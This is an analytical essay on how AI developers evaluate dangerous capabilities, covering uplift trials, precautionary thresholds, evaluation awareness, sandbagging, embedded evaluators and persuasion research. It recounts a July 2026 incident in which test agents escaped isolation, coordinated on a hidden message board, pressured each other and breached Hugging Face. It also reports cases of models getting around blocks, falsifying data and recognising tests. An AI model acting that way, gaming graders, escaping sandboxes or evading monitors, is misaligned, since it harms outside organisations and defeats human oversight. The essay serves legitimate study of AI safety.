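Hong and colleagues reported a randomized trial of this kind in February 2026, with 153 participants and models from mid-2025. The main outcome was completing a set of laboratory tasks, which 5.2% of participants with AI did, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. If the groups were about the same size, that is four people against five. The researchers also estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical single task by about 1.4, but the interval around that estimate was wide and included no effect.

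With only four successes with AI and five without, the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. AI could therefore have almost doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to nearly 13%, and the trial could have missed it. Small benefits at each step could also compound. If AI really multiplied the success rate by 1.4 at each of five independent steps, it would multiply the success rate for the whole sequence by 1.4^5, or about 5.4. The trial didn't show such an effect, but so few people finished that measuring the final outcome precisely would take a much larger trial.

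Exam scores can overstate how much a model helps novices. An exam question describes the problem accurately and includes the details that matter, but a novice may not notice that a culture looks wrong, or may leave out the one detail that would explain it. The novice also has to recognize good advice and carry it out by hand, and spoiling one sample can make the attempt fail even if the model's answers were correct.

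OpenAI's thresholds compare the model's score with experts' scores, while uplift compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has other tools. The virologists averaged only 22% on the virology exam, yet they can presumably do laboratory work. A model that scores 56% can answer many questions about unusual problems, but it may not help a beginner with ordinary ones much more than a search engine would.

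Exams can also understate how much a model helps, because a real user can ask follow-up questions, send photographs and return the next day with new results. The trial's participants used models more than a year older than those on sale now, and beginners may have become better at using models since then.

The newest system cards still rely heavily on tests of the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) separates the biology tests that inform its High and Critical decisions from those it includes only for information. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that both models are rated High in biology and chemistry. Their scores fell slightly on the tests for High and improved a little overall on the tests for Critical. He doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating, but he isn't confident.

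Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 includes a version of the same virology exam among the tests for CB-1, the company's threshold for help with known weapons. Anthropic judged that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons.

SecureBio's work on Astra shows that a high score does not necessarily mean a practical danger. On a test of evading biosecurity screening, a helpful-only version of Astra gave the first response SecureBio had ever awarded full marks. SecureBio's experts then reviewed the response, had doubts about its efficiency and reliability, and left open whether it would work in practice.

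### Why "cannot rule out" often counts as a crossing

At OpenAI, staff compile the test results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's leaders. Under OpenAI's framework, the group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a deep dive. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. If all the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may clear the model without a deep dive, so a badly designed automated test could end the process too early.

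The harder case is a model that passes the rule-out tests. It may be dangerous, or the tests may have become too easy, and a laboratory trial that could distinguish the two might take months. Developers who treat such a model as having crossed the threshold are comparing two possible mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that:

- there is a 10% chance that the model has crossed the threshold
- unnecessary safeguards would cost $50 million in delays and lost customers
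- releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cause $2 billion of expected harm

Applying the safeguards wastes an expected 0.9 × $50 million = $45 million. Leaving them out has an expected cost of 0.1 × $2 billion = $200 million. Applying them is cheaper on average whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 50 / 2,050, or about 2.4%. Safeguards are therefore justified even if the developer thinks the model is probably safe, unless it can show that the chance is below a few percent, which is difficult with small tests.

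The two mistakes affect different people, however. The company bears the losses from delay, while most of the harm would fall on others, so a company that counted only its own losses would be less cautious. Safeguards also have drawbacks for the public. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their own systems.

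A precautionary rating can also last a long time without anyone establishing whether it is correct. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025. Fourteen months later, the Astra card still described the rating as precautionary and said that laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". If developers treat every strong model as High, the rating gives customers and regulators less information about which models are more dangerous, and developers have less reason to pay for a conclusive trial. A precautionary rating is still better than releasing the models without protection while waiting for that trial.

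Anthropic presents some of its evidence as an argument that readers can challenge step by step. The August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The report also lists limitations, including that the models may have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes. This format makes it easier to see which conclusions would fail if one claim were wrong, but Anthropic still judges its own argument.

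### Testing whether a model can do AI research

OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement describes an effect on the work of all its researchers, and a test before release can measure only parts of that. OpenAI used five tests for Astra:

- finding 41 real faults in OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days
- writing fast, correct low-level code for OpenAI's own chips
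- speeding up the training of a small language model on one chip
- improving an existing open model within five hours
- solving 72 data-science problems, mostly from public competitions

In the training test, the score is the share of the original training time that the model saves:

score = (original time − new time) / original time

The best human solution scores 72.4%, so it would cut a 100-minute run to about 28 minutes. Astra did better than Sol, but OpenAI cautions that success with a small model doesn't show that Astra could plan and run the training of a frontier model.

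The test of improving an open model compares the AI's version with a reference version that the model's developers had already tuned. If the original model scores 20 on a benchmark, the reference 60 and the AI's version 50, the AI earns (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.75. The test is useful for noticing when models approach human level, but the score can't exceed 1, so it can't distinguish an AI that matches the human developers from one that greatly surpasses them.

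Astra scored 32 out of 41 (78%) on the research faults. OpenAI said this was below its indicative threshold, which the card doesn't specify, and concluded that Astra had not reached High. With only 41 tasks, a score of 78% is compatible with a true success rate of about 63% to 88%, so a model close to the threshold could score above or below it by chance.

OpenAI reached a different conclusion about its next major release. On 17 November, 75 days after the Astra card, it determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement, while the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't. thezvi quotes OpenAI's description of Astra as the first model meeting that threshold that the company has deployed externally, which leaves open whether an internal model met it earlier. He credits OpenAI for admitting the result, but doubts that the extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when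 they were needed most.

For this threshold, the framework specifically requires stronger security but no separate safeguard before release. That makes sense if the main danger is that someone steals the model or that research inside the company accelerates. A test just before release comes late, though, because the model may already have been speeding up OpenAI's research for weeks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the new card, OpenAI says it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers.

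### Leaving a margin for the next model

Safeguards take time to build, so a developer that starts building them only after a model crosses a threshold may have to hold the model back or release it with weak protection. Under its framework, OpenAI starts work on safeguards when forecasts suggest that a model is likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding that it has. If forecasts suggest that a model could be dangerous during its development, OpenAI tests an intermediate version instead of waiting for the finished one. In June 2025, it announced preparations for the High threshold in biology, about a month before it first treated a model as having reached that threshold.

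A forecast becomes a safety margin when the developer sets a lower alert line and acts when a model passes it. Suppose a model is dangerous at a score of 60, and the developer expects:

- 8 points of improvement before the next round of tests
- 5 points from better prompts and tools that users will find after release
- an error of up to 4 points in the forecast

The alert line is 60 − 8 − 5 − 4 = 43. A model that scores 45 is well below the danger level, but the developer should start building safeguards because the next model could cross the threshold before anyone tests it.

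The weak point is the expected improvement, because gains vary widely between tests. On the SHP2 protein test, the score rose from 0.30 for Sol to 0.40 for Astra, so two more steps of the same size would reach the threshold of 0.60. On the AAV test, the score didn't rise, so a straight-line projection would never reach the threshold. Cyber ability improved much faster. Of 22 challenges about breaking out of restricted software environments, Sol solved one and Astra solved ten. A margin based on average past gains would have been far too small for a jump like that. Basing it on the largest past jump would be safer, but it would treat more models as dangerous before they are.

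Price is also worth forecasting, because a cheap model can give many more people access to the same ability. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that eight weeks after OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, it released a second Critical model, Terra, at a tenth of Astra's price per token. OpenAI's suggested uses for Terra include reading invoices and entering them into accounting software, the kind of work the building firm's agent does.

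A model can reach a threshold before its developer has updated its framework as planned. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update its framework again before it had one. It then rated both Astra and Terra Critical under the old version.

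## How far can a test result be trusted?

Developers rely on test scores to rate a model High or Critical, and those scores can be too high or too low. They overstate a model's capability if it has seen the answers, and understate it if testers prompt the model badly or the model holds back on purpose. Tests of propensity can also mislead because a model may act differently when it recognizes a test.

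### Answers the model has already seen

OpenAI used newly published software flaws in Astra's hacking tests so that the model couldn't rely on memory. It took similar care with some of its alignment tests, which measure whether a model respects its instructions and limits. OpenAI built one of these tests after it finished training Astra. In it, a second model blocks one of the agent's commands. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at the highest reasoning effort, and Astra never did.

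A new test can still resemble the training. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train its models against prompt injection and to measure the result. Prompt injection is the attack in which hidden instructions could make the building firm's agent pay a fraudster. On the GPT-Red test, the share of attacks that succeed fell from 3.77% to 0.21% with Astra. If an attacker had 15 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would fall from about 44% to 3%, a 14-fold improvement.

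Gray Swan, a company that develops such attacks, tried 1,810 of its own and found only a threefold improvement. With 15 attempts per scenario, its attacks succeeded an estimated 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. The comparison is rough because the attacks differ. One possible explanation is that Astra learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks better than attacks in general.

A model with internet access can also look up answers during a test. In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents worked out the answers to a hacking test from code available online. OpenAI's scoring program checked only the answer, so a cheated answer would have earned the same mark as an honest one. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that also assess how a model completed a task.

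### Tests that are too easy

OpenAI has retired two older tests of prompt injection because recent models pass nearly all of them. The usual remedy is to write harder questions, often based on cases that existing models got wrong, but choosing questions from those cases favors new models. Suppose two equally good models each fail 10% of a large set of questions, and their failures are unrelated. If the developer builds a hard test from the older model's failures, the older model scores 0% and the newer one scores about 90%.

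OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem in its test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Automated attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models, so OpenAI expected those models to do worse. Half the prompts came from an attacker OpenAI hadn't used in training. This helps show whether Astra's resistance extends to unfamiliar attacks, but it doesn't remove the bias against older models.

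### Setups that hide a behavior

Poor prompts and tools can hide what a model can do, and the test setup also affects what it tends to do. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). The targets were also simulated, so nobody was harmed.

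By contrast, Astra never attacked the surrounding systems in OpenAI's own test of a similar tendency. On 9 September, six days after publishing the results, OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It pointed out that the test covered only two planted services and so provided limited evidence about other tasks.

One remedy is to let the test change in response to the model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes "auditor agents", AI agents that look for misbehavior and adapt each attempt to how the model responded to the last one. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI turns confirmed findings into fixed tests that it can run on every model.

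### Models that recognize a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognizes or suspects that it is being tested. Testers usually measure this by reading the model's written reasoning and counting how often it mentions being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a very high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest. The older GPT-5.5 made them in 27.7% of samples at the very high setting.

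These rates make good behavior hard to interpret. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo doesn't consider Astra's low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because Astra often recognized the tests and Apollo had only three days to run them.

Testers can sometimes correct for a model's awareness that it is being tested, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and recognizes half of its tests. Testers will see misbehavior in 1% of runs. If the model always writes down its suspicions, they can leave out the runs where it does so and find the true rate of 2%. If it recognizes every test, they will see no misbehavior and have no runs left for estimating the true rate. They also can't make the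 correction if the model recognizes tests without mentioning it.

OpenAI applied this correction to a simulation of everyday programming. The company took 54,218 tasks that employees had given to its coding agent, Codex, and had Astra and Sol each continue from the same point while another model simulated the tools.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged for serious misbehavior | 73 | 34 |
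| Share of tasks in which the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

After OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Awareness that the models put into words therefore doesn't explain the improvement. Unstated awareness could still explain it, and thezvi believes that Astra often recognizes tests without saying so. He also quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of awareness.

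Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI found that models that reason a lot about how they will be graded respect warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One possible reason is that a model becomes careless when it thinks nothing in its environment is real. Models that scored better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models, even though they couldn't predict how often a model would misbehave.

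The UK institute's hacking results are uncertain for the same reason. Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, and it sometimes noticed flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets that it recognizes as fake, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But the institute notes that in actual security incidents, other developers' models have described real parts of their surroundings as simulated.

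OpenAI addresses this by making tests more realistic and continuing to check them against real use. It has to repeat this work for each generation of models, because a new model may easily detect a test that its predecessor did not.

### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging is a particular problem for rule-out evaluations, because a model that fails on purpose gives the same result as one that lacks the ability.

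Astra sandbagged and sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to, but that doesn't show it would do so without being told to. The UK institute, which gave no such instruction, found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

Testers often can't tell from a model's actions alone whether it failed deliberately. The model's written reasoning can help, but this evidence is becoming less reliable. OpenAI says that if the trend continues in future models, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehavior. The company is investigating methods that examine activity inside the model instead. METR has published MALT, a dataset with examples of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and other behavior that undermines tests. Researchers could use it to check whether a detection method works.

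thezvi raises the possibility of sandbagging in connection with GPT-6.2, whose scores fell slightly on the biology tests for the High threshold. He says he is worried about sandbagging in general more than about those scores. The drop could also be chance, and the published scores can't settle which it was.

### The Hugging Face incident

A test can also cause harm while it is running. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, a model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. The set included 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and some tasks may have had no known solution. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it uses for customers. It meant to keep the agents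 off the internet and to keep those with separate tasks from working together.

Most of the harmful activity came from an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. The activity had begun during training, weeks before the tests.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents on an internal service that supplies software packages |
| 26 May | An agent uses the same service to reach the internet |
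| Late May | An OpenAI team notices some of this activity, but the leaders who later handle the security response don't learn how significant it is |
| 4–8 July | The agents' heavy use crashes the service. OpenAI rebuilds it, and agents soon regain their message board and internet access |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face using exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws |
| 13–19 July | Agents attack OpenAI's own network and gain full control of a research cluster |
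| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An OpenAI security alert leads to an investigation, which connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI identified four kinds of misaligned behavior behind the incident. The agents cheated to get higher scores, a habit that training had reinforced. They rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board came from the 198 that no model had solved. They communicated with agents working on other tasks, and they adopted goals from one another. One agent hesitated because its task didn't cover attacking an outside company, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part.

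Most of the agents already had the correct answers to their tasks. They had read online that the test's scoring program also checked whether the solver had used the intended flaw, so they kept attacking Hugging Face, hoping to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the program had no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior separately and published their own report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's.

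OpenAI also blamed its own arrangements, because it already had software that monitored models' reasoning but didn't run it on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later test, OpenAI found that the setup it uses for ChatGPT can reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. Removing safeguards helps testers see what a model can do, but it also makes the test more dangerous.

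Other developers had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of such admissions, including one about a hacked Australian government website. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

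### Reviews before internal use

The model that did most of the damage was never meant for customers, so a review just before release would not have covered it. Even for a model that does reach customers, such a review comes after the company has spent months training it, testing it and perhaps letting employees use it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: the incident, and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold.

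Before employees could use Astra, OpenAI required it to pass alignment tests, then gave it only a restricted deployment at first. In November, it described a general system with three stages. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarizes them:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
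| Internal use | Employees use it for real work, outside the isolated environments | Alignment, filters for dangerous requests, monitoring |
| External use | Customers use it | Alignment, filters, investigation of misuse afterwards |

The safety review before each move to the next stage covers both the model and its safeguards. Moving a model to internal use lets it do much more, because it can then reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. The company therefore first tests whether the model respects restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. At the external stage, OpenAI also has outsiders test its most capable models.

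These reviews still leave a gap, because the research stage starts before the model has passed any of them. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were at this stage. OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone during training, so it depends on isolation and monitoring.

On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training used a fault in its isolation to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

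OpenAI has since built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so most of the delay in a future incident would probably come from deciding to give the order.

On 28 September, OpenAI also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. This would add a check during the research stage. OpenAI wants this documentation to eventually become a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but it concedes that matching the rigor of those industries will be hard.

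### Who judges the results?

Outsiders have less of a conflict of interest than OpenAI's own staff, but they see less and can't block a release under OpenAI's framework.

| Assessor | Access | Independence | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Widest | Lowest, because they assess their employer's product | Advisers recommend, and OpenAI's leadership decides |
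| Government institute, such as the UK's | An unreleased model, for a limited time | High, but it depends on the developer for early access | None under OpenAI's framework |
| Outside evaluator working on one release, such as Apollo | An unreleased model, sometimes for only a few days | Moderate, because the developer controls access | None under OpenAI's framework |
| Embedded evaluator | Selected models, training records and staff, for weeks or months | Moderate, because the company has to agree to the scope | None under OpenAI's framework |

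METR, an outside evaluator, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it free access to their models. It lists 22 assessments and reviews, 19 of them marked as partnerships with companies. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. Outside evaluators need the developer's permission to assess most leading American models.

A periodic report can reveal weaknesses in a company's methods, but it can't catch a new problem as it develops. METR's Frontier Risk Report, also produced through a partnership, covered February and March 2026 and came out on 19 May. By then, OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages for a week. In May and June, OpenAI began training the research models involved, so even a perfect assessment of February and March could not have examined them.

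Embedded evaluators are meant to reduce this delay by working inside the company. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access", matching a pledge by Anthropic. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, whose terms thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes:

| Organization | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
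| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
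| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

METR and Apollo now have more access. METR can examine intermediate versions of a model and records of its training, which should help it find behavior that never appears in tests of the finished model. Apollo previously had three days with Astra and now has four months at the company.

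Outside evaluators still have much less access than an employee does. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's Slack and only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. Von Arx considers such conversations important because employees can point out what an outsider has missed.

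thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had asked to analyze internal incidents, but the agreed scope is narrower. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired, all closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation, say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things.

The publication rules give the evaluators some protection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can also explain how removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers may learn that something is missing but not what it is.

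OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. These points are a fair defense of a pilot project, but they don't explain why the terms fall short of what Altman promised two months earlier. ITPro reports that OpenAI links the program to the White House Accord, under which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

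### Missed dangers and false alarms

A developer with doubtful evidence can miss a real danger or restrict useful work because of a false alarm. More sensitive monitoring misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks and seriously misbehave in ten of them. If a monitor catches 90% of the bad tasks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it raises nine correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct, even though it classifies 99.9% of tasks correctly.

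The best response to an alert depends on how much disruption a false alarm would cause. Pausing one task for an hour causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. OpenAI therefore expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In a case like Hugging Face, an hour's pause would have done almost no harm compared with a break-in at another company.

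Broader precautions are much more burdensome. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead. Halting all training of the most capable models can delay useful products as well as dangerous ones. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it doesn't know whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Common rules would reduce that disadvantage because rivals would have to take similar precautions.

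Companies also tend to discover false alarms sooner than missed dangers. Staff notice a false alarm within hours because it interrupts their work. They may discover a missed danger only weeks later, as happened with the agents' messages in May, or never. So a company that adjusts its alarms based on the mistakes it notices will tend to make the alarms less sensitive, even if missed dangers do far more harm.

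## Which serious harms do these definitions leave out?

The dangers that developers list and test for are mostly sudden disasters that investigators could trace to a model. Some critics say the lists omit serious harms, such as voter manipulation, the slow weakening of institutions, and the discrimination and abuse that people already suffer. Others accept the lists but think developers are wrong to look for the danger mainly inside the model.

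### Harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind and the EU's Code of Practice both list manipulation as a danger. OpenAI tracked persuasion in 2023, dropped it in April 2025, and took it up again in 2026 to comply with the Code. After dropping it in 2025, OpenAI relied on its published rules for how models should behave, a restriction on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

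OpenAI's governance framework describes the risk as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", for example through influence operations or election interference. OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release over testing beforehand has some merit. A tester who asks a model for a persuasive message about immigration can't learn whether the next person to ask will be a student or a foreign intelligence agency, whereas a company that watches its customers might notice 500 new accounts requesting the same message. But monitoring finds a campaign only after it has begun, and a developer can't monitor a model that people run on their own computers.

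Testers can at least measure how persuasive a model is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

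The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. In most groups, the best persuader could win £1,000, and the debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
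| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, practicing against the AI and studying its answers | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive because they wrote more. They wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of checkable claims they made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that a partner had lied was almost unrelated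 to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with similar results. How much factual detail a message contained mattered more than whether it was tailored to the individual, and studies of tailoring have conflicting results. A developer that tested only for psychological targeting might therefore miss the main source of a model's influence.

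In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control group. Talking to a professional canvasser, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased it by 6.6 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

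### Does manipulation meet the five criteria?

Persuasion can clearly be measured, at least one conversation at a time. It also looks net new if the description of the outcome includes scale and cost. A million 14-minute conversations would take human canvassers about 233,000 hours. At the £140 an hour that the researchers paid canvassers, wages would come to £33 million, and a campaign would first have to find the canvassers. An AI system can hold the conversations in parallel.

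Severity is much less certain. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whereas the most consequential act in these experiments was giving away part of £1. Persuasion could plausibly cause mass death, for instance through a campaign against vaccination in an epidemic, but that would require many people to have long conversations with a machine they didn't seek out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people a message reaches often matters more than how persuasive it is. Their participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the results may not apply to people who would never agree to such a chat, or to persuaders the audience already trusts.

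The effect fades, so the harm may be neither instantaneous nor irremediable, but that depends on what people do before then. A voter who changes her mind for only two weeks may help elect a government for five years. The Code also covers manipulation of "high-stakes decision-makers", for whom reach and duration matter little. A single conversation might be enough to lead an employee to make the wrong choice about shutting down a model. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned system could sway the people who audit it, which would make persuasion part of loss of control.

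OpenAI can therefore defend leaving mass persuasion off a list of the worst dangers, but its preference for monitoring doesn't justify skipping the tests. A developer could measure a model's persuasiveness before release, as it does for hacking, and combine the result with an estimate of how many people the product will reach. The experiments also suggest making replies on political subjects shorter and slower as a safeguard, though this would reduce honest explanation along with manipulation.

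### Disruptions that build up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh doubts that an AI catastrophe has to be one large event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the usual "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, smaller disruptions weaken society over years until an event that it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Her illustration, set in 2040, runs roughly like this:

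1. Fabricated content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and criminals have turned hacked household devices into networks that can attack power grids.
2. Surveillance has worn away trust in governments. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.
3. An AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents.
4. Financial markets, already unstable because of AI trading, crash. Riots follow.
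5. Governments can't coordinate a response because they face crises at home and their citizens no longer believe them. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Almost any developer's list would include the cyberattack in step 3 but leave out the first two steps, even though they determine whether society recovers from the blackout or collapses. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much those steps could matter. Suppose a blackout leads to collapse only if three defenses all fail: engineers can't restore power, governments can't steady the markets, and the public ignores emergency instructions. If each fails independently 10% of the time, the chance of collapse is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If years of disruption raise one failure rate to 50%, the chance rises to 0.5%. If they raise all three to 50%, it rises to 12.5%.

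An analyst who studied each of the three kinds of disruption separately would find that it multiplied the danger by five, but together they multiply it by 125. Under the Code's "compounding or cascading" characteristic, providers should consider such combinations. But each provider examines only its own model, and in this case several companies' products might each have weakened a different defense.

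Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most of those economies recovered, so the example also supports the objection. The second objection is that nobody could predict such a complicated process. She replies that the complexity is real and is a reason for better monitoring. She concedes that researchers don't yet know which warning signs would show that a society was near collapse, and proposes simulations as a next step. Until somebody finds those signs, the theory gives regulators reasons to monitor but no threshold for acting.

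She proposes that many bodies each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks that spread between banks. She would keep central oversight of advanced AI development for the decisive risks.

### Losing influence without a disaster

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that has no final catastrophic event and needs neither an attacker nor an AI system that disobeys. Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. They argue that this is partly because people deliberately control these systems, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but mostly because the systems can't run without human work. Firms pay people because they need workers, and a government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably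 cooperative.

AI could remove the need for people's work and cooperation. A firm that insists on human review of every decision loses business to one that doesn't. As machines take over the work, wages become a smaller share of the economy, and consumers' choices have less influence over it. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states that depend on oil revenue. Automated security forces might follow an order to fire on a crowd, which human police and soldiers can refuse.

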